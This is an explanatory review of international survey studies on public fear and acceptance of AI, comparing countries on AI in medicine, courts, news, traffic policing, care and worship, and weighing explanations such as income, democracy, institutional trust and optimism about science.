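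One explanation is that Indians expect both large benefits and large harms. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 94 per cent of Indians expected AI to bring a range of benefits and 78 per cent were concerned about negative outcomes, but only 22 per cent thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Someone with these views could be quite afraid of an AI doctor and still want one, especially if human doctors are scarce.

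The questions also differ, since asking about trust in AI systems in general may bring to mind a chatbot that answers questions, whereas "AI being a doctor" suggests that no human doctor is involved. Dong and colleagues deliberately did not specify how AI and people would share the work, because the details would have varied by job. Respondents in different countries may therefore have imagined different arrangements.

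Differences in how people use rating scales could also explain the results. Indians scored high on both fear and trust, and the Japanese scored low on both, as would happen if Indians chose higher numbers on every question. China does not fit this explanation. Its people were among the least afraid, yet Gillespie and colleagues found that 68 per cent were willing to trust AI and only 10 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Response styles may exaggerate the contrast between India and Japan, but they can't explain why India and China have similarly high trust but differ so much in fear.

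Fear of job loss is another possible explanation. In the Gallup International Association's survey, Indians were the second most worried public about AI replacing their own work, and a young Indian who hopes to become a manager has a reason to fear AI managers regardless of their warmth or sincerity. Dong and colleagues did not measure worries about jobs, privacy, discrimination or science in general, so they can't say how much the match score would add to a model that included those worries.

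The survey asked only about fear, not hope, which its authors acknowledge may have encouraged negative answers. Respondents also rated the traits before they rated their fear, which may have prompted them to think about AI in terms of warmth and fairness. If so, the link between match scores and fear could be even weaker in ordinary life.

### When the survey took place, and AI since then

The study appeared in the January 2026 issue of *American Psychologist*, according to Dong and colleagues' publication record, but the survey is several years older. The article gives no dates for the fieldwork, though the reference numbers of its ethics approvals contain the year 2021 and the journal received the manuscript in March 2024.

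In an interview published on 21 April 2023 in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *This is us*, Mengchen Dong described a project in which people in Japan and China were more optimistic than those in Germany and the United States about AI taking over roles such as doctor and care worker. This was very probably the 20-country study, so the fieldwork had probably ended by then. Respondents therefore answered either before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or in the first few months after it. They first watched a video whose examples included Siri but not ChatGPT.

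AI has become far more capable since, and many people who had only talked to Siri have now had long conversations with a chatbot. Although the question concerned AI "at its full potential" rather than AI at the time, people probably judge what a technology could become by what they have seen of it. Someone who has found a chatbot patient and imaginative may well give AI higher ratings on several traits.

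The model predicts that this would reduce fear only slightly, by about two points for two more matched traits. Even going from no matched traits to all eight would reduce fear by only about eight points, less than the gap of more than 11 points between India and Japan. These predictions hold only if higher match scores cause people to be less afraid, which a survey taken at one time can't establish. People who are already comfortable with AI may credit it with better qualities.

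People in 17 countries became less trusting of AI and more worried about it as its use spread, as The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports. Gillespie and colleagues asked some of the same questions in these countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and again about two years later. Although different people answered each time and the questions did not concern the six occupations, the result makes it unlikely that better AI has simply reassured everyone. GZERO Media reports that in the June 2026 poll of 15 countries, just over a third of people ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

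Greater capability can increase fears that the match score does not capture. Even if it seems warm, an AI system that performs well enough to replace a doctor threatens doctors' jobs more than one that does not. A convincing manner can also raise the match score without making the system better at its work. Dong and colleagues warn that companies could use language to make AI seem to have whatever traits a country's people want in a doctor or a judge.

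Experience may also have changed what people fear. When surveyed, most people had never seen AI do any of these jobs, so they could only imagine it. Dong and colleagues distinguish this kind of fear from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an AI system after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. A patient who has since received bad medical advice from a chatbot has a reason for fear that hardly any of the 10,000 respondents could have had.

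## Medicine, courts, news, policing, care and worship

Dong and colleagues asked people how much they feared AI doctors and judges, but deliberately left open whether a human would still be involved. Studies of single tasks are often more specific about this, which helps separate resistance to AI from resistance to losing the person who does the job now.

### Medicine

The largest of these studies, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Staff collected the questionnaires in 26 languages between February and November 2023, mostly in radiology departments.

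In one question, patients were asked how they would like a diagnosis to be made if AI were about as accurate as doctors.

| Preferred arrangement | Europe | Asia | North America | South America | Africa | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 7% | 6% | 5% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Together, doctors decide | 77% | 67% | 74% | 72% | 69% | 80% |
| Together, equal authority | 11% | 17% | 14% | 12% | 16% | 10% |
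| Together, AI decides | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| AI alone | 3% | 7% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

At least two-thirds of patients on every continent wanted a doctor to make the decisions with help from AI. Hardly anyone wanted the doctor to work without AI.

Patients sounded more willing to hand over authority when the question did not offer them a doctor. In Asia, 55 per cent said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, compared with 36 per cent in Europe. Yet only 10 per cent of Asian patients chose to give AI the final say. People can be willing to rely on AI and still prefer a doctor, so a survey that asks only about AI will overstate how keen they are to replace doctors.

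Patients also rated three uses of certified AI software. Overall, 68 per cent were positive about AI as a second opinion for doctors, 59 per cent about AI analysing X-rays and 55 per cent about AI diagnosing cancer. The order was the same on all six continents, but the gap between the second opinion and cancer diagnosis was 15 to 20 points in Europe, the Americas and Australia, and only 6 or 7 points in Asia and Africa. This suggests that an assisting role reassures Asian and African patients less than patients elsewhere, although the questions about X-rays and cancer did not rule out a doctor's involvement.

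Most patients in every region also preferred an AI system whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one they could not follow. The majority ranged from 63 per cent in Asia to 81 per cent in South America.

These percentages describe the patients who filled in the form, not the populations of continents. Only 728 of the patients were in Africa, and 55 per cent of those had a university degree. Busch and colleagues found no significant link between education and general attitudes to AI, so the overrepresentation of graduates may matter less here than in other surveys. The choice of hospitals probably matters more, because differences between hospitals accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in answers. A different set of hospitals could have changed the regional figures noticeably.

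The sickest patients were the most sceptical. Among those who described their health as very poor, 26 per cent would trust AI with a vital decision, compared with 50 per cent of those in very good health. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences of treatment may reduce trust in new technology. Careless answers could also contribute, because someone who always ticks the lowest option will report both very poor health and low trust in AI. Only about 200 people said their health was very poor, so a few dozen careless responses would affect the result. If the link is real, surveys of healthy people overstate acceptance among the people whom medical AI would affect most.

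### How Germans and Chinese weigh risk and benefit

People may reject a use of AI because it seems dangerous or because it seems pointless. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these reasons in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from diagnosing illness to determining warfare, and showed a random 15 to each of 52 German and 60 Chinese participants. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

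The average overall judgement was +20 among the Chinese and −12 among the Germans. The Chinese saw less risk (4 against 18) and more benefit (22 against 7). Brauner and colleagues then calculated how risk and benefit combined into the overall judgement across the 71 statements. Leaving out a small term that made no significant difference, their results are:

German judgement = −10.3 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

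Chinese judgement = +10.3 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

If both groups rate a use of AI at 40 for risk and 40 for benefit, the predicted German judgement is −10.3 − 13.5 + 28.6, or about +5, and the predicted Chinese judgement is 10.3 − 18.5 + 19.4, or about +11. A risk rating 20 points higher lowers the German judgement by about 7 points and the Chinese by about 9. A benefit rating 20 points higher raises the German judgement by about 14 points and the Chinese by about 10.

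The Germans therefore gave risk *less* weight than the Chinese did, even though they were the more cautious group. They were more cautious because they saw more risk and less benefit, and because they started from a lower point. If the Germans had perceived the same average risk and benefit as the Chinese but kept their own formula, their average judgement would have been about +4, roughly halfway between the two countries' actual averages. Differences in perception thus account for about half of the gap. The rest comes from the formulas, mainly from the 20-point difference in where they start.

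Something besides risk and benefit made the Chinese participants more favourable. Brauner and colleagues suggest it was trust in the government, which they did not measure. The Chinese participants may also have been more willing to use the positive end of the scale.

The samples are a serious weakness. The researchers recruited through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and family. The median age was 25 in the German sample and 28 in the Chinese one. The formulas draw on all 71 statements, but on average only about 11 Germans and 13 Chinese rated each one. With so few raters and such varied ratings, chance alone could shift the gap between the countries on a single statement by about 45 points in either direction.

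| In ten years, AI… | China: risk | China: benefit | China: overall | Germany: risk | Germany: benefit | Germany: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | −10 | 60 | 53 | 17 | 42 | 46 |
| decides on medical treatments | 20 | 23 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 15 |
| talks with old people in care | −33 | 38 | 62 | −22 | 56 | 11 |
| administers justice | 0 | 0 | 29 | 52 | −21 | −55 |
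| makes political decisions | 21 | 29 | 13 | 59 | −7 | −41 |
| writes news independently | 12 | 0 | 10 | 18 | −24 | −36 |
| supervises behaviour in public | 23 | 41 | 3 | 28 | 22 | −28 |
| supervises private life | 40 | −37 | −25 | 73 | −18 | −64 |

### Courts and public decisions

The German and Chinese participants roughly agreed about AI that diagnoses illness, but were 83 points apart on AI that administers justice. The Chinese participants' ratings were 32 points higher on average, but even allowing for that, the gap on justice is probably not due to chance. There is no human judge in the statement about justice, so it seems to describe AI replacing judges. The Germans thought this dangerous and useless. The Chinese were neutral on its risk and benefit, but still judged it fairly positively.

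In the 20-country survey by Dong and colleagues, people in China, as in the other 19 countries, feared AI more as a judge than in most of the other jobs. That survey had 500 Chinese respondents, compared with about 13 for this statement, so it is a far better guide to where courts rank. It would therefore be rash to conclude that the Chinese public welcomes AI judges.

The groups differed less consistently on other decisions about people's lives. The Chinese were favourable to AI that decides who gets an important loan (+24), while the Germans were unfavourable (−27). But both groups were negative about AI that decides hiring, promotion and dismissal, the Chinese slightly more so (−21 against −15). A general willingness to accept decisions from machines would not explain the Chinese scores.

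There is fairly little research on AI in government. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 21 concerned public administration, compared with 29 on security and 26 on healthcare. Biały and colleagues argue that trust in diagnostic AI may depend on trust in the health system as well as on the software's accuracy. Similarly, a defendant's choice between an AI and a human judge could depend on whether they think the judges are fair or corrupt.

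### News

The German ratings suggest that people can reject AI journalism without being especially afraid of it. Germans rated the risk of AI writing news independently about the same as their average for all statements, but they rated its benefit at −24, compared with an average of +7. Chinese respondents also rated its benefit well below their average. This could explain why people in most countries have so little fear of AI journalists even though few want to read them.

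The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, surveyed people's comfort with AI-made news for its *Digital News Report 2025*. Press Gazette reports that 44 per cent of Indians were comfortable with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, compared with 11 per cent of people in the United Kingdom. According to ThePrint's *Indians biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it*, the figure was 10 per cent in both Belgium and Finland. Indians were also much more likely to get news from chatbots, with 18 per cent doing so each week, compared with 3 per cent in the United Kingdom.

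The Reuters Institute warns that its samples in Nigeria and Kenya are more educated than the population and consist of English speakers. Similar caution applies to its Indian figure, because other online surveys of India have reached mostly urban graduates. Still, a gap of more than 30 points is hard to explain by sampling alone.

Europeans' discomfort with AI-produced news does not depend on how much they trust journalists. Trust in news in Finland is among the highest of any country, at 67 per cent, while in the United Kingdom it has fallen by 16 points since 2015. Satisfied readers have little reason to want AI to replace journalists, and dissatisfied readers apparently don't see it as a remedy either.

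People in most countries don't expect AI to improve the news either. YouGov's net scores for 37 markets are the share of people who expect more of something minus the share who expect less. People expected AI to make news cheaper to produce (+29), which mainly benefits publishers, and more up to date (+16), but less accurate (−8) and less trustworthy (−18).

In a separate survey in June and July 2025, YouGov asked people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States how comfortable they were with news made with different levels of human involvement. The survey was for the researchers Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher. Reporterzy.info, a site about the media, reports that 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21 per cent with news made by AI under human control, and 62 per cent with news made entirely by people. Human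 control therefore closed only 9 points of the 50-point gap between news made entirely by AI and news made entirely by people. These figures combine all six countries, so the results for Argentina and Japan could differ.

### Policing the roads

Traffic cameras allow a cleaner comparison because people in most countries already know the version without AI. In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed the same three systems to 197 people in China, 201 in Europe and 203 in the United States. In the first, human operators watch the footage and report accidents. In the second, AI watches the footage, recognises accidents and violations, and identifies the vehicles and people involved. Security officers then decide what to do. The third adds public shaming by using AI to recognise offenders' faces and display their photographs, names and identity numbers on roadside screens.

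Participants saw a picture and a description of each system, in varying order, and answered four questions about whether they accepted it. These are the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender:

| System | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI, with officers acting on its reports | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI with public shaming | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

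Respondents differed little in their views of ordinary cameras. Replacing the operators with AI lowered acceptance by about one point in Europe and America but did not lower it in China.

The rest of the table is much more convincing because the groups rated ordinary cameras similarly. If Chinese participants gave higher numbers to everything, or were reluctant to criticise any state surveillance, they should have rated ordinary cameras higher too. Two of the four questions were also worded against the system, so a habit of agreeing would not have raised the score.

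Wang and colleagues report the gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is large. For AI surveillance, the gap was 1.04 between China and Europe and 1.30 between China and the United States. For public shaming, the gaps were 1.76 and 1.58, respectively.

These *d* values are almost identical to the gaps in points, which implies a standard deviation of about one point, rather small for individual ratings on a seven-point scale. The researchers appear to have divided the gaps by the variation left over after their model removed stable differences between respondents, which makes *d* larger than the usual calculation would. The differences in points are a safer guide, and a gap of more than one point on this scale is still substantial.

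Participants did not see AI surveillance as an improvement over human operators anywhere. Europeans and Americans thought it would be less capable of making roads safe, riskier and less transparent. Chinese participants were indifferent to the change, rating the two about equally on all three counts.

The public shaming system was the least accepted in all three places. Chinese respondents rated it only 0.27 points lower than AI surveillance without shaming, and still above the middle of the scale, while Europeans rated it a full point lower. The system combined facial recognition, the disclosure of names and a public display, so the study can't show which of these features people objected to.

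The samples were not representative. The researchers recruited partly by asking participants to pass the survey on, and did not record education. The questionnaire was available only in English and Chinese, which excluded Europeans who were not comfortable in either language. Participants judged a short description, and might behave differently on a street that had had such cameras for years. Wang and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains why opinions of ordinary cameras have converged, and that Chinese people may accept AI surveillance because they encounter more of it.

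Acceptance of AI in China has limits. In the study by Brauner and colleagues, Chinese participants were close to neutral about AI that supervises public behaviour but clearly negative about AI that supervises private life.

### Care

Chinese participants liked the idea of AI as a conversation partner in elderly care more than almost anything else on the list. German participants were only mildly positive about it, although they thought it more useful than the Chinese participants did and saw little risk in it.

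Their formula predicts a judgement of about +37 from those ratings, but they gave +11. With so few raters, the difference may be due to chance. Or Germans may have had an objection that neither "risky" nor "useful" captures, such as a feeling that old people deserve human company. Their other answers fit this second explanation, since they rated AI that reduces our need for relationships with other people at −62, against −11 in China, and AI as a family member at −13, against +20.

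The statement left unclear whether the AI would replace a human visitor or fill hours when nobody would otherwise visit. The 35-country survey by Yankouskaya and colleagues, in which an AI companion was the most widely accepted of the four roles, had the same ambiguity. Conversation is also only a small part of a care worker's job. Someone happy for a machine to chat with her father may not want it to wash him or decide when he needs a doctor.

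### Worship

In worship, researchers have observed what people do after a machine takes a human's place. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) begins with a study at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar gives sermons. Visitors who had heard Mindar found their preacher less credible, and donated less to the temple, than visitors who had heard a human priest. But visitors were not randomly assigned to a preacher, so those who heard the robot may have come more out of curiosity than devotion.

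The researchers therefore ran a second study at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where they randomly assigned people to hear a robot or a human. Those who heard the robot again found it less credible and made smaller donations. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence that the robot itself caused the difference.

Robot preachers were seen as less credible than human ones in Japan, despite its reputation for liking robots, and in Singapore, where one might also expect them to do well. Comfort with robots in general should therefore not be assumed to extend to every role. An online experiment with Christians in the United States found a similar loss of credibility when people believed that AI had written a sermon, and linked it to doubts about whether AI can think and feel. The three studies used different preachers and audiences, so we cannot tell from them whether the loss is greater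 in one country than another. They also compared only a human with a machine, and did not test combinations such as a priest reading a sermon that AI helped to write.

### Which orderings recur

The most consistent pattern is that people prefer AI to have less authority within a task. In both Germany and China, people preferred AI that diagnoses illness to AI that decides on treatment, and liked AI that "decides about our death" least of the three (+7 in China and −83 in Germany). Both groups also preferred AI supervision in public to AI supervision of private life. In the hospital survey, using AI for a second opinion was the most preferred option on every continent.

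Rankings of whole occupations are less stable. Across all 71 statements, the German and Chinese judgements had a correlation of 0.63, so the two groups usually, but not always, liked the same statements. The correlation would probably have been higher with more raters, because chance errors in the averages weaken it. Chinese participants rated administering justice above writing news, and conversation in elderly care above medical diagnosis. German participants reversed both rankings and much preferred diagnosis to conversation in elderly care.

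Countries seem to disagree least about AI in medicine, provided that a doctor remains involved. The widest disagreements in these studies are mostly about AI that exercises power over people, in courts, in politics and on the roads. News is an exception, because Indians and Britons differ widely on AI's use there even though it involves no such power.

### Whether a human in charge raises acceptance

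Keeping a human in charge seems to make AI more acceptable in most places, but the size of the effect varies widely. Brauner and colleagues included one statement in which AI is always subordinate to people at work and another in which people can no longer control it. The first scored 59 points higher than the second among Chinese respondents and 89 points higher among German ones. Hospital patients in Asia and Africa also wanted doctors to decide, but by somewhat smaller majorities than patients in Europe.

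People also seem to want the human to do more than sign off on a machine's work. In the hospital survey, respondents preferred to keep the doctor and add AI. The second traffic system removes the operator and leaves an officer to act on the AI's reports. Although a human still made the final decision, acceptance in Europe and America fell by about a point. News made mostly by AI under human control met a similar response.

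In China, the same change to the traffic system did not affect acceptance. This is the clearest evidence that the value people place on human involvement varies between countries, but it does not show that people in China would accept AI replacing their doctors as readily.

The patients strongly preferred that a doctor make the final decision, but Busch and colleagues had told them to assume that AI and doctors were equally accurate. Under that assumption, letting the doctor decide would not reduce accuracy. The survey did not ask whether patients would still want a doctor to overrule an AI that made fewer mistakes than doctors.

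## Income, political institutions and faith in science as explanations

People in emerging economies are more willing to trust AI than people in advanced ones. This may be because AI offers them more, because their governments have shaped what they expect from authority, or because they think more highly of science. Each explanation makes predictions about individuals as well as countries, so researchers can test it on more than a ranking of countries.

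### What AI offers a poorer country

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI brings people in emerging economies greater benefits relative to what they already have. For example, an AI screening system adds much more to a clinic with no nurses than to one with three. People who see gains like this have a reason to trust AI and learn how to use it. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Gillespie also mentions AI's growing role in these countries' economic development.

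If the argument is right, people in emerging economies should notice more benefits from AI, and 82 per cent report them, compared with 65 per cent in advanced economies. Poorer countries should also be more favourable. According to the Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, people in every country that Ipsos polled with a GDP per person below about $36,000 (adjusted for local prices) expected more benefits than drawbacks. Singapore was an exception, both rich and optimistic. The most cautious countries included Norway and Switzerland, which are among the more trusting advanced economies in the 47-country survey, so the order of the rich countries depends on the survey.

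Other data fit the argument badly. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies from just before the pandemic. Of those who gave a clear answer, 85 per cent of Indians thought AI was a good thing for society, but the next four were Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, all rich, at 78 per cent or more. Brazil and Malaysia, at about 55 per cent, were similar to Britain and the United States. In the more recent World Values Survey, a group of ten countries that includes Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan and Peru was slightly less favourable than a group of mostly richer ones (57 against 61 per cent of people with a view). Poorer countries' more favourable views of AI are clearest in online panels, although Pew's 2026 survey also found more concern in rich countries.

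Among individuals, the relationship between income and trust is reversed. Across the 47 countries, 69 per cent of people with high incomes were willing to trust AI, but only 32 per cent of people with low incomes were. This counts against the idea that AI appeals most to those with the fewest alternatives. One likely reason for the gap is that people need some skill to benefit from AI, and 70 per cent of high earners had training or education in it, compared with 18 per cent of low earners.

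Gillespie's argument could still hold at the country level if people in emerging economies trust AI because they hope it will make the whole country richer. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how they expect AI to affect the national economy, then check whether those expectations explain the gap in trust.

### How much AI literacy explains

The gap in trust remains after adjusting for age and education, but knowledge of AI is a more promising explanation. Half the people in emerging economies report some AI training or education, compared with 32 per cent in advanced ones, and people with training are much more likely to trust AI (60 per cent against 37). A rough calculation shows how far this could go. If training caused the whole 23-point difference in trust, the extra 18 per cent of people with training would raise trust in emerging economies by

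0.18 × 23 = 4 points.

That is less than a quarter of the 18-point gap between the two groups of countries. The true effect is probably smaller, because people who already like AI are more likely to take a course in it.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the survey's full report by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, uses a structural equation model (a set of linked regressions) to compare four influences on trust. The strongest was confidence in institutions (0.62), a measure that combines the belief that existing rules are adequate with confidence in governments, companies and others to use AI in the public interest. Expected benefits came next (0.23), followed by AI literacy (0.11) and worry about risks (−0.08).

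These influences affect acceptance both directly and through trust, which itself has an effect of 0.43 on acceptance. The total effects on acceptance are therefore:

Institutions: 0.17 + 0.62 × 0.43 = 0.44

Benefits: 0.22 + 0.23 × 0.43 = 0.32

Literacy: 0.12 + 0.11 × 0.43 = 0.17

Expected benefits matter a good deal for acceptance, as they must if Gillespie's argument is right. Once the model includes all four influences, living in an emerging economy has almost no direct effect on acceptance (0.03 at most).

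This result shows which beliefs are associated with the gap, but not why people in emerging economies hold them. It may also overstate the role of institutions. Confidence that companies will use AI well is similar to trust in AI, and someone who likes AI for other reasons will probably express both. A tendency to agree with survey statements would also strengthen the correlation.

Literacy explains trust better in some countries than in others. Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, surveyed 11,259 people who had used AI technologies. Confidence in one's own ability to use AI predicted trust in only some countries, whereas a positive attitude to AI predicted it consistently. If people come to like AI because they can use it, adjusting for attitudes would hide part of the effect of ability on trust. Even so, a government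 could not count on training to raise trust.

### Democracy and the emerging-economy gap

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared the national averages from the 47-country survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores each country from 0 to 10 using 60 indicators on matters such as elections and civil liberties. On average, people in more democratic countries accepted AI less, trusted it less and considered it less trustworthy. Democracy scores alone accounted for 47 to 60 per cent of the variance between countries, depending on the attitude.

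Democracies differ from other countries in many ways, so Kiss and Rosa-García also adjusted for age, gender, education, GDP per person and AI literacy. This reduced the link with democracy by 61 to 75 per cent. The link remained statistically significant for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, but not for trust. After the adjustments, perceived trustworthiness is about a third of a point lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, in a country that scores five points higher for democracy.

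They then examined how much of the gap between emerging and advanced economies remained after adding democracy scores and the other controls. The figures are in points on the survey's answer scales:

| Attitude | Original gap | After adding democracy | After adding all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Trust | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

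Kiss and Rosa-García describe the reduction from adding democracy as 35 to 40 per cent, but the figures in the table imply 35 per cent for acceptance, 42 per cent for perceived trustworthiness and 45 per cent for trust.

Taking account of democracy reduces the gap between emerging and other economies by over a third. Similarly, taking account of whether a country is an emerging economy reduces the link between democracy and acceptance by 47 per cent, and democracy's links with perceived trustworthiness and trust by 39 and 36 per cent. Emerging economies tend to be less democratic, so the two explanations overlap, and the regressions can't show which one accounts for the differences between countries that both could explain.

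### What 47 countries can show

The survey had more than 48,000 respondents, but a study of political systems has only 47 cases, one for each country, and interviewing more people in each country would not add any. The full model uses 11 characteristics to explain the differences between them, about one for every four countries. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so the 47 countries provide fewer than 47 independent pieces of evidence.

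In the full model, the link between democracy and trust is not significant, but there are too few cases to rule one out. A rise of one standard deviation in democracy goes with a fall of 0.17 standard deviations in trust, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 0.41 to a rise of 0.08. One standard deviation in trust is a typical difference between countries. The estimate for acceptance, a fall of 0.24, lies well inside that interval, so democracy may be as closely linked to trust as to acceptance, or not linked to trust at all.

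The link with democracy does not depend on a few extreme cases. It became somewhat steeper when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. It also held with democracy scores from 2017, so it can't simply be a result of recent AI weakening democracy. Two other democracy indices gave similar results, but all three measure much the same thing, so their agreement doesn't rule out some other cause that is correlated with democracy.

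*European reactions to AI in full and flawed democracies* (Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in the flawed democracies had more positive attitudes to AI than people in the full democracies, but the two groups did not differ in their trust in AI solutions. This resembles the pattern in the 47 countries, although it is even harder to separate democracy from income and history with only eight countries.

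### Why democracy might matter

Kiss and Rosa-García propose three ways a political system might shape attitudes toward AI. People who often face unexplained official decisions may get used to them and stop demanding explanations from machines (habituation). They may have learned to defer to authority, including the authorities that introduce AI. Or they may defend the system they live under to feel better about it, and extend the same tolerance to AI systems whose workings they cannot see. The study did not test any of these explanations, but other answers from the 47-country survey are relevant to them.

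Habituation implies that people in less democratic countries care less about safeguards. The survey asked whether measures such as clear accountability and the possibility of human intervention would make people more willing to trust AI. Agreement was highest in Turkey and Nigeria, at 89 per cent, and lowest in Japan, by far the most democratic of the three, at 69 per cent. A tendency to agree with survey questions may have raised the Turkish and Nigerian figures, but they are not evidence that people there have stopped wanting safeguards.

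The higher confidence in emerging economies seems to concern business more than the state. In emerging economies, 84 per cent of people had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to use AI in the public interest, compared with 64 per cent in advanced economies. For confidence in their own government, the figures were 65 and 58 per cent. This pattern does not fit the explanation that deference to political authority produced the gap, since the two groups should then differ most in their confidence in government.

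The tendency to defend the existing system is harder to test. Confidence in the government's use of AI is high in China and Saudi Arabia, as this explanation predicts. But it is also high in Norway, where people could have good reasons to be confident.

People under authoritarian rule may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes if they suspect that the authorities can read their answers. Kiss and Rosa-García did not test for this, but two results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. The link with democracy held when China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt, where guarded answers seem especially likely, were excluded. In the traffic study, Chinese participants' ratings of ordinary cameras showed no sign that they were afraid to criticise surveillance. A better test would randomly assign people either to answer directly or to use a method that hides their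 individual answers, and then compare the two groups.

### Trusting institutions, or trusting a machine instead

People might accept AI because they trust institutions to control it. They might also welcome it because they distrust the officials it would replace, for example because those officials take bribes. Flanders and Nungsari call the first the stewardship pathway and the second the substitution pathway. People who think their officials are honest should be more favourable to AI if the stewardship pathway holds, and less favourable if the substitution pathway does.

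Most of the survey evidence supports stewardship. Rice and Wu averaged each person's trust in the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders on a scale from 1 to 4. Each additional point multiplied the odds of thinking AI is good for society by 1.66, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of holding that view to 62 per cent. Trust in business leaders was most strongly linked to a favourable view of AI, while trust in the military had no link.

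The link between trust in institutions and a favourable view of AI was statistically significant in 17 of the 20 economies. In the other three, India, South Korea and Taiwan, people with more trust in institutions also leaned towards a better view of AI. If the main influence in any economy were people favouring AI as a substitute for institutions they distrusted, more trust should have lowered the odds of a favourable view there, but it did so in none of the 20.

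Flanders and Nungsari come closer to testing the role of corruption. Their measure of institutional legitimacy combines confidence in institutions with beliefs that corruption and electoral unfairness are low. Within the ten countries of the group that includes Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan and Peru, people who saw their institutions as more legitimate were more favourable to AI. Legitimacy was relatively low in this group, so if people turn to AI as a substitute for institutions they distrust, that pattern should have had a good chance of appearing there.

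However, when the prediction model took account of many other answers, greater confidence in the government or political leaders sometimes led to a less favourable predicted view of AI. This is weak evidence for substitution because answers about different institutions overlap, but it is a reason not to treat trust in different institutions as the same.

Substitution is more plausible for particular decisions than for AI in general. Flanders and Nungsari cite Molina and Sundar's research on online content moderation, in which people who distrusted other humans trusted AI more. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) argues for a similar connection using data on students in Colombia.

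The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* gives some experimental evidence of cause and effect. More than 11,000 people in several countries, including Austria and Germany, answered questions about discrimination in recruitment. Those who first considered discrimination by human recruiters were then less concerned about discrimination by AI, while those who first considered AI became more concerned about human recruiters. Thinking about human failings can therefore make AI seem less objectionable, at least briefly and in hiring. The experiment does not show that people in countries with corrupt officials want AI to replace those officials.

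Distrust of officials would lead people to favor AI only if they also believed that officials couldn't control it. A patient who pays bribes to be seen sooner may welcome a system that ranks patients by their symptoms. But if she thinks the clinic can pay to change the ranking, she gains nothing from the system. In the 47-country survey, at least half of Colombian respondents lacked confidence in their government to use AI in the public interest, so distrust of officials could easily extend to the AI they run.

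Flanders and Nungsari suggest an experiment that keeps an AI system's abilities the same but varies who runs it, who owns it and how much human oversight there is. Researchers could also vary whether the system assists officials or replaces them. If people favour AI as a substitute for officials they distrust, those who think officials are corrupt should prefer replacement, especially when an independent body runs the system.

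### Optimism about science

People who believe that science and technology make the world better have an obvious reason to expect the same of AI, and in the World Values Survey this belief is the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI. Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on 287 pieces of information about each person. Given one person who was favourable to AI and one who was not, the model identified the favourable person 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Without the question about this belief, the figure fell to 75 per cent. The drop was small because many other answers contain some of the same information, but it was as large as the drop from removing every question about science and technology.

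The analysis also included ten models for each of the 24 countries. Optimism about science was among the ten strongest predictors in at least one model for every country, and in at least half the models for 20 countries. Gender, the next most consistent predictor, was in the top ten in at least half the models for only five countries.

Rice and Wu found much the same using different questions and data collected years earlier, before ChatGPT. A positive view of the effects of science was the best individual predictor of a favourable view of AI, and was statistically significant in 19 of their 20 economies. Some of the connection is built into the questions, because AI is a technology and people may answer questions about science and AI with the same general optimism. Flanders and Nungsari reply that AI also raises particular worries, such as surveillance and lost jobs, which someone who admires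 science may well share.

Broader values predict views of AI much less well. Across Flanders and Nungsari's eleven value profiles, the share of people favourable to AI ranges only from 49.1 to 62.2 per cent, and a person's profile accounts for 0.7 per cent of the variance in views of AI. Highly secular people who are liberal about personal choices appear in both the most favourable profile and one of the less favourable ones (54 per cent). Within most profiles, optimism about science separates supporters from sceptics better than the values that define the profile do.

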